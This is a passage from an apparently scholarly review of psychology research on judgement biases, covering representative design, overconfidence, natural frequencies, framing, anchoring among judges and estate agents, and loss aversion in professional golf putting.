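The psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard because they chose their participants carefully but generalised about human reasoning from whatever tasks they happened to set, perhaps even a single problem. He proposed representative design, in which researchers define the situations to which their results should apply, then either sample those situations at random or build ones that keep their natural features.

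Brunswik tried this in a 1944 study of how people judge size. For four weeks an experimenter periodically followed a student through her daily routine, stopped her at random moments, asked how large the object in front of her was, and then measured it. The 180 judgments showed how well she judged size in her own surroundings, but they came from only one person.

Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, examined 143 studies of how people weigh several facts at once, as a judge does when setting bail. When researchers invented their own cases, even those who cited Brunswik or his followers rarely took his advice to make the cases representative of real ones. In 33 of 42 such studies, they combined the characteristics of a case mechanically, which breaks the natural links between them and can produce cases that never occur.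 None of these researchers removed the unrealistic cases.

It is unclear how much the artificiality of a task matters. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared realistic and artificial cases. In six, people weighed the facts differently in the two kinds of case, while the other three teams reported no difference. In one of the six, seven livestock experts judged the breeding quality of pigs. They seemed to use at least nine characteristics when they read a list of facts about each pig, but fewer than three when they looked at photographs. The study probably exaggerates this difference, because each expert rated only eight photographs, too few to reveal the influence of many characteristics.

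### Overconfidence with chosen and random questions

The best evidence for Brunswik's view comes from research on overconfidence. Participants answer questions such as whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants, and say how sure they are, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. Overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage of answers they get right. In the classic studies, when people said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 80% of the time, and when they said 90%, they were right about 75% of the time.

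In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that the choice of questions could produce this result. Suppose someone knows only that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports and Baltimore does not. Among the 50 largest American cities, this clue points to the larger city about 60% of the time. A person who has picked this up from experience will choose Atlanta with 60% confidence. The answer is wrong, because Baltimore is larger, but the confidence is reasonable. Whether the person looks overconfident over a whole quiz depends on which pairs of cities the researcher includes:

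| Pairs of cities in the quiz | Confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Chosen so that the clue often misleads | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Chosen so that the clue usually works | 60% | 80% | −20 points |

The first row uses the real figure for the airport clue, and the other two use invented figures. Quizzes can easily come to resemble the middle row, because questions with surprising answers are more interesting.

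Gigerenzer and his co-authors then tested people on randomly drawn pairs of German cities. Participants were 70.8% confident on average and got 71.7% right. On questions that the researchers had not drawn at random, participants were 66.7% confident and got 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by 13.8 percentage points.

The random questions were also much easier, and difficulty by itself can affect overconfidence. Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson examined this in 2000 using 130 data sets. On average, overconfidence was pronounced for selected questions and close to zero for representative ones. The difference remained when they controlled for difficulty. Dhami and colleagues regard this as strong support for Brunswik, although one of them, Hoffrage, had also worked on the 1991 study.

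Winman found a similar pattern for hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, after learning an answer, that one would have known it. He told participants, for example, that life expectancy was higher in Bulgaria than in Egypt, and asked which country they would have picked. With selected questions, 14 of 20 participants did better in hindsight than they had without the answers, compared with three of 20 when the countries were drawn at random.

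Overconfidence can also occur without trick questions. In *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* (2014), Winman, Juslin and colleagues gave representative questions to 213 adults recruited from random lists of people in Uppsala. Participants who were good with numbers showed no overconfidence, but those who were weaker with numbers did. A study of university students alone might have missed this difference. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked people to compare randomly drawn pairs of American states and still found overconfidence, especially about which state had the higher high-school graduation rate. On that question people did no better than chance but felt fairly sure.

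A random sample of quiz questions is a fairer test than a collection of surprising ones, but it is still not a sample of everyday judgements. Hardly anyone needs to know which of two random cities is larger. In everyday life, people often have to make a judgement because the answer isn't obvious, as when an investor compares two similar companies.

### The mammography problem in counts

In their 1995 experiments, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tried a version of the mammography problem that used counts of women instead of percentages. Participants read that 10 out of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, that 8 of every 10 women with breast cancer test positive, and that 95 out of every 990 women without it also test positive. They had to say how many of the women who test positive have cancer. The answer is 8 out of 103 (8 + 95), the same 7.8% as before.

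Psychologists call counts of this type natural frequencies, because a doctor would get them by seeing 1,000 women one after another and keeping a tally. A participant given percentages has to do one subtraction, two multiplications, an addition and a division, whereas natural frequencies require only the addition and the division.

Natural frequencies also make it harmless to ignore the base rate. The numbers 8 and 95 already reflect how rare the disease is, so a participant who forgets that only 10 women in 1,000 have cancer can still get the right answer. Other counts do not work this way. If participants read that 800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive, and 96 of every 1,000 without it, forgetting the base rate leads to

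800 / (800 + 96) ≈ 89%.

More correct answers therefore don't prove that people have begun to account for base rates, because whoever wrote the problem in counts has already done so for them.

In the 1995 experiments, 46% of answers were correct when problems used natural frequencies, compared with 16% when they used percentages. The average over many studies is lower. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which natural frequencies raised the success rate from 4% to 24%. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) puts the usual range with natural frequencies at 20% to 50%, depending on the features of the task. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students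 given four problems solved an average of 7% with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies.

Gigerenzer concludes from such results, in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, that the evidence does not support the claim that people generally fail to reason by Bayes' rule. He cites a group of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% correctly worked out a woman's chance of cancer after a positive mammogram. After they had learned to translate percentages into natural frequencies, 87% did. But these doctors had been taught the method. Without training, about three quarters of people in the meta-analysis failed even when they were given the counts.

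Weber and colleagues found one reason for this by asking participants to write down their working. Many who received natural frequencies converted them back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder calculation. The researchers attribute this to schooling, because German pupils practise statistics mostly with probabilities and may come to see counts as not quite proper mathematics. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 American college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers, so the people most likely to struggle with percentages may gain the least.

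Psychologists still disagree about why the counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suggested that the human mind evolved to handle counts of events, because our ancestors met risks one case at a time and never as percentages. Supporters of the rival "nested sets" account think counts help because they make it obvious that the eight women are among the ten, and the ten among the 1,000. Fenwick and colleagues point out that diagrams, training and skill with numbers also improve answers to problems in percentages, which is hard to explain if good answers depend entirely on a format we evolved to handle.

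### Wason's cards in a bar

Hardly anyone chooses the right two cards in the abstract card task. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a more familiar rule with students in Florida, where the drinking age was then 19. The students imagined they were police officers checking that people in a bar obeyed the rule "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19." Each card stood for one customer, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The visible sides were "beer", "Coke", "22" and "16".

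The officer has to check what the 16-year-old is drinking and how old the beer drinker is. Their cards correspond to the A and the 7 in the abstract version. Nearly three quarters of the 40 students chose these two cards, but none solved an abstract version.

The students in Nairobi also did much better with a drinking-age rule than with numbers and colours. But a realistic story isn't enough. Griggs and Cox found that the students in Florida weren't helped by a rule about which means of transport someone took to which city, or by a postal rule that had worked well in Britain, where people knew it from experience.

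The drinking-age version may also be a different task. In the abstract version, participants have to find out whether a rule is true, while the police officer knows that the rule is in force and only has to catch anyone who breaks it. The officer has no reason to turn over the "22" card, whereas the matching card in the abstract task, the 2, can be informative, as Oaksford and Chater argued. Success on the drinking-age version therefore shows that people can reason well about rules of conduct, but not that they would reason equally well about a scientific hypothesis described in more familiar terms.

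### Why the conjunction fallacy survives

Winman and colleagues, citing earlier experiments led by Håkan Nilsson, write that the conjunction fallacy does not seem to shrink when researchers sample the material as Brunswik recommended. In their own study of adults in Uppsala, people who were better with numbers committed the fallacy slightly less often, but the rate was high at every level of skill.

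Part of the explanation may lie in how people combine probabilities. Nilsson and others found that people often take something like a weighted average of the two probabilities, when they should arrive at a figure no higher than the smaller one. Suppose that a participant thinks there is a 5% chance that Linda is a bank teller and an 80% chance that she is a feminist. If the participant gives the lower figure a weight of 0.7 and the higher one 0.3, the estimate for "feminist bank teller" is

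0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 80% = 27.5%,

although it cannot correctly exceed 5%. An average of two different numbers is always higher than the smaller one. Someone who averages will therefore commit the fallacy with almost any pair of statements, whether a psychologist invented them to mislead or drew them at random. In a quiz about cities, by contrast, the airport clue is right for some pairs and wrong for others, so the choice of pairs determines the score. Averaging can't be the whole story, because people make the error less often when the two statements clash, as in "Alan is bored with music" and "Alan plays jazz for a hobby".

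Asking for counts instead of percentages reduces the conjunction fallacy. In the 1983 paper that introduced the Linda problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Thinking of individual men apparently makes it easier to see that the second group is part of the first.

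### Reading about risks and trying them out

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a leaflet that gives the chance of a side effect, or from their own experience of what happens. Nearly all the classic gambling problems described the odds. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared the two ways of learning. Some participants read the odds and made a choice. Others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each of them as often as they liked to see what it paid, at no cost. They then made one choice that counted. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, give the results:

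| Gamble | Certain alternative | Chose the gamble after reading the odds | Chose the gamble after trying the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | 36% | 72% |

The first choice repeats, with smaller amounts, Kahneman and Tversky's question about 3,000 and 4,000 Israeli pounds. Most people who read the odds took the certain sum, as in the original, but only 12% of those who had tried the buttons did. According to prospect theory, people give too much weight to unlikely outcomes, such as the 20% chance of winning nothing, but those who learned from experience behaved as if they gave them too little weight.

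The average difference between the last two columns is 36 percentage points, but each figure comes from only about 25 people. Wulff and colleagues later analysed more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found an average difference of about 10 points. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, the gap is about 19 points when one option is certain, as in the table, and 7 points when both are risky. As with the effects in the Many Labs projects, later and larger samples found a difference in the same direction but smaller, here by about half for similar choices.

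The largest cause is that people don't try the buttons often enough. In the 2004 experiment they typically pressed 15 times in total, or about seven times per button. The probability of missing a 10% prize seven times in a row is

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%,

so nearly half of the people who press that button seven times will never see the 32. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, in which people typically pressed 20 times, they failed to see at least one of the possible outcomes in 36% of cases. They therefore thought they were choosing between different options from those that the readers saw. But the gap did not close entirely when researchers arranged for the outcomes that people saw to match the true odds.

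Another explanation, from Klingebiel and Zhu, is that a sample and a stated probability are different kinds of information. Someone who reads that an option pays 3 for certain knows that it always will, while someone who has pressed a button seven times and received 3 each time can only suspect it. Klingebiel and Zhu found that people who learn from samples respond strongly to how confident the sample lets them be that one option is better. If they are right, the experiment with buttons may remove the certainty itself, and so it doesn't show that the certainty effect is an artefact of wording.

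Choices based on descriptions can differ from choices based on experience even when no outcome is rare. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, used gambles with two equally likely outcomes. When gambles are described to them, people usually take more risks to avoid losses than to make gains, but participants who learned from experience did the opposite.

Neither group in the table was clearly more rational. An 80% chance of 4 and a 10% chance of 32 both average 3.2, slightly more than the certain 3, so the people who had tried the buttons did better than the other group on the first choice and worse on the second. Experience can also mislead people. The participants in 11 countries learned each icon's value only relative to its neighbour.

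### Finishing the sentence in the disease problem

More specifically, critics object that the disease problem describes the certain programme incompletely. In the "saved" version, participants read that 200 people will be saved under this programme, but not what will happen to the other 400. The description of the risky programme covers both possible outcomes. Some readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. If so, the two versions describe different programmes, and someone whose choice changes between them is not being inconsistent.

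Researchers can test whether missing information causes the framing effect by spelling out that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not, and by describing both programmes equally fully. DeKay (2026) did so in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, which repeated and extended his earlier work with Dou, and the effect remained. Missing information therefore can't be its only cause. It could still account for part of the 50-point gap in the original experiment, though later researchers have usually found a smaller gap.

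### Gigerenzer's dispute with Kahneman and Tversky

In the early 1990s Gigerenzer used results like these to attack research into heuristics and biases in general. He argued that many of the supposed errors would disappear if people judged frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. He also denied that they were errors. For statisticians who define probability as a long-run frequency, the rules of probability don't apply to whether Linda, one particular woman, is a bank teller.

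In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* (1996), Kahneman and Tversky argued that Gigerenzer had misrepresented their position and overlooked important evidence. They had already written in 1973 that heuristics "sometimes yield reasonable judgments and sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors", as Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) quote in *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*. They had also reported the benefit of counts, in the question about heart attacks, eight years before Gigerenzer made this benefit central to his case.

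Kahneman and Tversky's main argument was that people misjudge frequencies as well as probabilities. In 1983 they had asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The average estimates were 13.4 and 4.7. But every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second number should have been at least as large as the first. Words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily. Participants were estimating a count rather than the probability of a single event, and their answers still showed a conjunction error.

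They also defended the study of single events, because people act on their beliefs about such events. A patient has to decide whether to have a particular operation, and an investor has to decide whether to buy a particular share. The rules of probability don't determine what the patient should believe, but they can show that two of the patient's beliefs contradict each other.

The two sides disagreed less about the results than about how to interpret them. Gigerenzer was right that the size of a bias depends on how the question is asked, and the evidence on overconfidence shows that researchers' choice of questions can create most of an effect. Kahneman and Tversky were right that using counts or representative questions does not eliminate biases in general. They also have the stronger case that the errors are real, since a patient whose doctor explains a test result in percentages can be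 badly misled, even if the patient would have understood it in counts.

### How written problems replaced learning

Lejarraga and Hertwig believe that a change of method explains much of the modern view of human judgement. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed more than 160 experiments on people's intuitions about statistics, and concluded that probability theory could be the basis for a psychological model of judgement. Seven years later Tversky and Kahneman rejected this idea in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. By August 2020, one scholarly database listed 15,159 citations of their article and 497 of Peterson and Beach's.

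Much of the earlier work came from Ward Edwards and his group at the University of Michigan. In a typical experiment, participants knew that one bag held 70% red and 30% blue poker chips and that another held the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and drew chips one at a time, putting each one back, while participants repeatedly revised their estimate of which bag it was as the evidence accumulated. After 1974, researchers mostly gave people a written scenario and asked for a single answer. Lejarraga and Hertwig documented this shift in 604 experiments on Bayesian reasoning, the probability of combined events, framing and anchoring.

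They make a convincing case that the methods changed. People respond differently to risks they read about and risks they experience, so the change plausibly affected the results. But a count of methods can't show how the same people would have done on both kinds of task. The researchers' aims changed too. Tversky and Kahneman were looking for errors that would reveal how intuition works, which probably made them more likely to find errors.

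Edwards's participants also made mistakes. Suppose the experimenter draws eight red chips and four blue ones. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favor of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip cancels out one red, so the odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. That is a probability of about 97%, but people typically said 70% to 80%. They gave too little weight to the evidence, whereas people who neglect base rates give it too much. Peterson and Beach considered such answers good enough to call people intuitive statisticians, though Tversky and Kahneman would probably have called the answers biased.

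Tasks that leave out learning aren't always artificial either. Wulff and colleagues note that people can rarely look up the odds that a new business or a first date will go well, and have to rely on experience if they have any. But a woman who receives a positive mammogram usually can't learn what it means by trial and error. She has to work it out from what her doctor or a leaflet tells her, much like a participant with a written problem.

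## Do experienced professionals avoid the biases?

Experienced professionals show most of the biases, even on problems modelled on their own work. Physicians, judges and estate agents have all done so, though sometimes less strongly than students or the public. The best evidence that experience helps comes from dealers in collectable sports cards, who showed no clear sign of a bias that was strong among occasional traders. But financial traders did worse than students on a test of another bias. What people learn from their work seems to matter more than how long they have done it.

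### Physicians and forecasters

McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with chronic conditions to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients live and others how many die. Carleton College's *Options for treating a cancer* reproduces the figures:

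| Out of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after the treatment | 90 | 100 |
| Alive after one year | 68 | 77 |
| Alive after five years | 34 | 22 |

The other version gave the same facts as deaths, with 10 of the surgical patients dying during or soon after the operation. Either choice is reasonable, because surgery kills some people at once but leaves more alive after five years. The wording should make no difference, but all three groups found surgery substantially more attractive when the figures described survival. *Puzzle*, a popular retelling on Statistics.com, reports that 84% of physicians chose surgery with the survival wording and 50% with the mortality wording. The direction of the effect is more certain than these percentages, since the retelling simplifies the task. The physicians were also choosing as imaginary patients, not advising real ones.

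Wording also affects how doctors judge drugs. Suppose a drug cuts deaths from 4 in 100 patients to 3 in 100. Survival rises only from 96% to 97%, but mortality falls by a quarter. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) describes a study in which a treatment seemed least beneficial when the researchers gave survival rates and most beneficial when they gave the relative fall in mortality. Doctors were as prone to this as patients. People made the most accurate decisions when they saw all the figures together.

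Physicians committed the conjunction fallacy about as often as students. In their 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman tested 103 specialists in internal medicine. In one problem, a 55-year-old woman had a blood clot in her lungs after an operation, and the physicians ranked how likely she was to have various symptoms. One option was partial paralysis, which is very unusual with such a clot. Another was partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across five problems like this one, an average of 91% ranked the pair of symptoms above the unusual symptom alone. The average for students on the Linda problem and a similar one was 88%.

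The physicians probably didn't misread the question. Of 62 whom Tversky and Kahneman asked, 60 said they had taken each symptom to be one among several. When another 24 physicians discussed their answers, most seemed surprised and dismayed at having made such an elementary mistake. Medical knowledge evidently doesn't teach people that a pair of symptoms can't be more probable than either symptom alone. The experiment doesn't show that the error harms patients, though, since doctors seldom have to rank a symptom against a pair that includes it. Interpreting a series of diagnostic tests is closer to their daily work, and Discover's *What Happens When Medical Physicians Miscalculate Probabilities* reports researchers' concern that physicians misjudge the probabilities there as well.

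Tversky and Kahneman also tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% for both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations, although the two together are less likely than the suspension alone. Undergraduates made the same kind of error about a flood, but the gap was smaller (3.1% against 2.2%). The events differed, so the larger gap doesn't show that the professionals were worse.

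### Estate agents and asking prices

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale took 47 estate agents and 54 undergraduates to look round a house. The agents had nine years' experience on average. *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* (Lin, 2015) reports that everyone received the same information about the house and recent sales nearby, except for the asking price, which was one of four figures between $119,900 and $149,900. Agents who saw the lowest price valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw the highest valued it at $128,754.

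The anchoring index expresses this as a share of the distance between the anchors:

(128,754 − 114,204) / (149,900 − 119,900) ≈ 49%.

Each extra $1,000 on the asking price added nearly $500 to the agents' valuations. Kahneman wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that the agents were almost as susceptible to this effect as the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents denied it.

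Two later studies also found that agents anchor. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reports an anchoring index of 67% for agents and 86% for undergraduates. *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions* (Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 170 Polish valuers, brokers, managers and academics priced a flat from a short description. Five experts who saw no asking price had valued it at 217,000 zlotys on average. Participants who read a proposed price of 139,000 zlotys averaged 195,882, and those who read 295,000 averaged 267,508, which gives an index of 46%.

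Kazak and colleagues concluded that years of experience made no difference, but their test could not show this. They correlated experience with how far each person's estimate fell above or below the true value of 217,000 zlotys. If experience weakened anchoring, veterans given the low anchor would underestimate by less and veterans given the high anchor would overestimate by less, so the two changes would largely cancel out. A better test would compare the anchoring index of novices with that of veterans. Experience may help a little, because errors varied most among people with no more than five years in the business.

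Like the figures in the Many Labs anchoring questions, an asking price may be a reasonable hint, in this case about qualities of a house that the description leaves out. But the agents in Northcraft and Neale's study had seen the house themselves, and they denied using the price.

### Judges and irrelevant numbers

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave 167 American federal magistrate judges problems on five biases, rewritten as legal cases. In one, the judges decided how much to award a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. Considering this request cut the average award by 29%, from $1,249,000 to $882,000, although the $75,000 figure had almost nothing to do with the injuries.

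All five biases had a significant effect on the judges, but two of them, framing effects and base-rate neglect, seemed weaker than among lay people. The base-rate problem concerned a barrel that fell from a warehouse and injured a passer-by. Workers there secured one barrel in 1,000 carelessly. A carelessly secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time. The probability that carelessness caused the accident is

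(0.001 × 0.90) / (0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.0009 / 0.01089 ≈ 8%.

About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0 to 25%, and about as many chose 76 to 100%. The share who were correct is higher than usual for the mammography problem, but the judges had only four ranges to choose from, so a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time.

In 2001 the German researchers Birte Englich and Thomas Mussweiler asked trial judges to sentence an offender in a written case. The judges gave 24.4 months on average when they read that the prosecutor wanted 34 months, and 17.6 when they read that the prosecutor wanted 12. Judges may reasonably give some weight to a prosecutor's opinion, so in 2006 Englich, Mussweiler and Fritz Strack used demands that carried no information. In one experiment, legal professionals set the prosecutor's demand themselves by rolling dice that were loaded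 to total 3 or 9. According to a retelling on interest.co.nz, the average sentence was five months after a 3 and eight months after a 9. Experience didn't reduce the effect.

### How strong the evidence is in each field

*The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) reviewed research on management, finance, medicine and law. Professionals in all four fields showed biases, most often overconfidence, but the quality of the evidence varied.

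In medicine and law, the evidence comes mainly from vignettes, short written scenarios that participants respond to as if they were real. One review that Berthet cites covered 213 studies of medical decisions, of which 77% used vignettes and only 34% tested medical staff. Many of the others tested patients. Of the 72 studies of gain and loss framing, 39% found an effect, 39% found one only in some participants, and 22% found none. Framing therefore seems less dependable in medicine than McNeil's experiment alone would suggest. The evidence on relative risks is more consistent, as 25 of 29 studies found that they sway decisions.

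Berthet warns that a bias professionals show in a vignette may not affect their real work. For example, 90% of judges get Wason's card task wrong, but this doesn't mean that they look only for evidence that confirms their first impression of a defendant. A judge at a trial hears arguments from both sides and has longer to think. Vignettes can also make judges look more careful than they are, by leaving out influences that matter in practice. In a 1975 study of bail, judges considered a defendant's criminal record when they read invented cases, but in their own courts they followed the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively.

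Researchers can't simply study past mistakes instead, because hindsight distorts their view of what went wrong. Laura Zwaan and colleagues asked 37 physicians to list the biases in each of eight medical cases. The physicians identified 3.45 biases on average when the outcome implied that the diagnosis was wrong, but only 1.75 when it implied that the diagnosis was right.

Berthet rates the evidence from finance above that from other fields because it includes records of real trades. But most of those records come from private investors. Fund managers and other institutional investors seem to show the same biases less strongly, so the evidence from finance, though the strongest, is the least informative about professionals.

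In management, Berthet found many papers that blame famous business failures on a bias after the event, which is weak evidence. The best work is on overconfidence. Itzhak Ben-David and colleagues surveyed senior finance executives every quarter for ten years, asking for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the next year's return on American shares. The actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. The executives in any one quarter were all predicting the same return, so a few surprising years could have lowered this figure a good deal. But their ranges were also far too narrow by historical standards, averaging 14.5 percentage points when a range covering 80% of past returns would have spanned 42.

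### Card dealers and financial traders

The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask a higher price for something they own than they would pay to get it. In an experiment published in 2003, the economist John List tested whether trading experience removes this effect. At a sports card show, he gave each participant one of two souvenirs of similar value, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. If ownership made no difference, about half should have swapped, because about half would have received the souvenir they liked less.

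| Participants | Number | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 74 | 45% |
| Other visitors who traded at least six times a month | 30 | 47% |
| Other visitors who traded less often | 44 | 7% |

The dealers and frequent traders came close enough to 50% that the differences could easily be due to chance. The occasional traders mostly kept what they had received.

People who don't get attached to things may be more likely to become dealers, so this comparison can't prove that trading removed the bias. To address this, List ran a later experiment in which he gave extra trading experience to randomly chosen people, and they became more willing to swap. He also found that experienced card traders were more willing than others to exchange everyday goods such as mugs and chocolate bars, so what they had learned was not limited to cards.

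In a 2005 study by Michael Haigh and List, by contrast, professionals were more biased than students. The study tested 54 traders from the Chicago Board of Trade and 64 undergraduates for myopic loss aversion, in which loss-averse people judge each result separately instead of looking at the total. In each of nine rounds, participants could bet up to 100 units. They lost their bet two times out of three and otherwise won two and a half times the amount, so each unit bet earned about 0.17 on average. Some participants chose a bet and saw the result every round, while others chose bets for three rounds at a time and saw only the combined result.

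Seeing results less often makes the bet more attractive to a loss-averse person. Take someone with a λ of 1.5, for whom a loss counts one and a half times as much as an equal gain. Each unit bet in a single round is worth

1/3 × 2.5 − 2/3 × 1.5 ≈ −0.17,

so this person would refuse. Over three rounds, the person ends up behind only by losing all three, which happens 30% of the time (8/27). The combined bet is then worth about +0.06 to the same person, who would accept.

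Students who saw every result bet 50.9 units on average, and those who saw combined results bet 62.5. Traders bet 45 and 75 units, respectively. Less frequent feedback therefore raised the traders' bets by 30 units and the students' by about 12. Loss aversion is also more common among students than in the American public, so the traders reacted strongly even compared with a loss-averse group.

### When experience should correct a bias

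Psychologists used to disagree about expert judgement. Some emphasised how often it fails, while others, such as Gary Klein, studied firefighters and other people whose quick decisions were often good. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that a clear consensus has emerged since the 1990s. In 2009 Kahneman and Klein set out their shared view that people develop reliable intuition when their surroundings are regular enough to be predictable and they have plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

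Loewenstein, Weber and Moore found support for this in the laboratory. People who know the answer to a puzzle tend to be bad at predicting how many others will solve it, and some participants even paid for an answer that made their predictions worse. The error shrank when participants gained experience and learned how others had done.

The professions above differ in what their work teaches:

| Professionals | What their work shows them | Result in the experiments |
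|---|---|---|
| Card dealers | The profit or loss on each trade, usually soon | No clear endowment effect |
| Financial traders | Quick results that depend heavily on luck | More short-sighted than students |
| Estate agents | A sale price that the asking price may have influenced | Anchoring, in one study weaker than students' |
| Judges | No correct award or sentence for comparison | Anchoring |
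| Physicians | Whether a diagnosis was right, in some cases, but rarely whether a probability was | Conjunction fallacy about as common as among students |

The estate agents show how feedback can mislead. If buyers also anchor on the asking price, an overpriced house may sell for more than it otherwise would, and the sale will seem to confirm the agent's high valuation. Judges make similar decisions for years, but nobody can tell them that a 20-month sentence was right and a 24-month one was wrong. Specialising doesn't solve this problem. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2009) found that administrative law judges, who hear disputes within government agencies and often specialise in one kind of case, also decided mainly by intuition.

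The traders are the hardest case for the theory, because they make decisions constantly and see the results within minutes or hours. But chance can make a good bet lose or a bad one win, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision was sound. Traders may also learn to react to short-term losses because their employers do. The theory can explain the traders only if "clear" feedback means feedback about whether the decision was sound, a condition added after the finding was known. A stronger test would be to predict in advance which professionals will show a bias.

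A little experience can even create a bias. In a 2010 study by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, trainee doctors in internal medicine reviewed six cases and then quickly diagnosed eight new ones. Four of the new cases resembled ones they had just seen but had different diagnoses. Second-year trainees did worse on these four than on the others because they tended to repeat the earlier diagnosis. The trainees were more accurate when they later reconsidered the cases carefully.

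### Students as stand-ins for professionals

Researchers often test students because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, and they assume that the results apply to both. In a 2015 review of economic experiments that had tested both groups, Guillaume Fréchette found that most would have led to the same conclusion with either group alone. In the experiments above, professionals and students mostly showed the same biases in the same direction. Physicians and graduate students shifted their choices the same way on the lung cancer problem, and real estate agents and undergraduates both gave higher estimates when the asking price was higher.

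Students are a poorer guide to the size of a bias in professionals than to whether it exists. Student results would have overstated anchoring among estate agents in the study by Da Silva and colleagues and understated short-sighted loss aversion among Chicago traders, so no single correction would work for all professionals. Students also can't show effects that only long practice produces, such as the card dealers' willingness to swap.

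In a study that Berthet describes, Gerard Hodgkinson and colleagues found similar results in students and managers. They asked management students to act as board members of a company and choose between a safe and a risky strategy. When the description emphasised gains, 45.5% chose the safe strategy, compared with 9% when it emphasised losses. Among students who first drew a diagram of the causes and effects they had considered, 36.4% chose the safe strategy whichever description they read. Senior managers at a bank showed the same pattern on a different scenario. Drawing the diagram may have removed the framing effect, but the students' percentages imply groups of only about 22 people, so the study could have missed a gap of up to 28 points.

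## Do laboratory biases show up in behaviour outside the laboratory?

Some do. Professional golfers putt slightly less accurately when trying to beat par than when trying to avoid falling behind it. Asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires tend to alternate their decisions, as if they thought a run of identical decisions must be a mistake. People who do badly on tests of bias report more evictions and other misfortunes. But researchers can seldom control what people face outside the laboratory, so they have to rule out other explanations one at a time, and the effects they find are often modest. Government programmes based on the research have changed behaviour much less than published studies suggested they would.

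### Putting for par

In most professional golf tournaments, only a player's total number of strokes counts, but every hole also has a par, the number of strokes a professional typically needs. Finishing a hole one stroke under par is a birdie, and finishing one stroke over is a bogey. Saving a stroke counts the same whether it earns a birdie or avoids a bogey. Pope and Schweitzer (2011), in *Is Tiger Woods Loss Averse?*, used this fact to test for loss aversion in highly experienced people with a lot of money at stake.

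Suppose golfers judge each hole separately and treat par as the reference point. A birdie is then worth 1, a par 0 and a bogey −λ, where λ again measures how heavily a loss counts. Sinking a putt for birdie instead of missing it gains 1 − 0 = 1. Sinking a putt for par gains 0 − (−λ) = λ. A golfer with a λ of 2 has twice as much reason to concentrate on the par putt as on the birdie putt, although either putt saves one stroke.

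The PGA Tour, the main American professional tour, uses lasers to record where each ball stops to within an inch. Pope and Schweitzer analysed 2.5 million putts by 421 golfers from 2004 to 2009. Golfers were about two to four percentage points less likely to sink a birdie putt than a par putt from the same distance. Since nobody assigns golfers to putt for par or birdie at random, the two kinds of putt might differ in other ways, and much of the study consists of checks on these:

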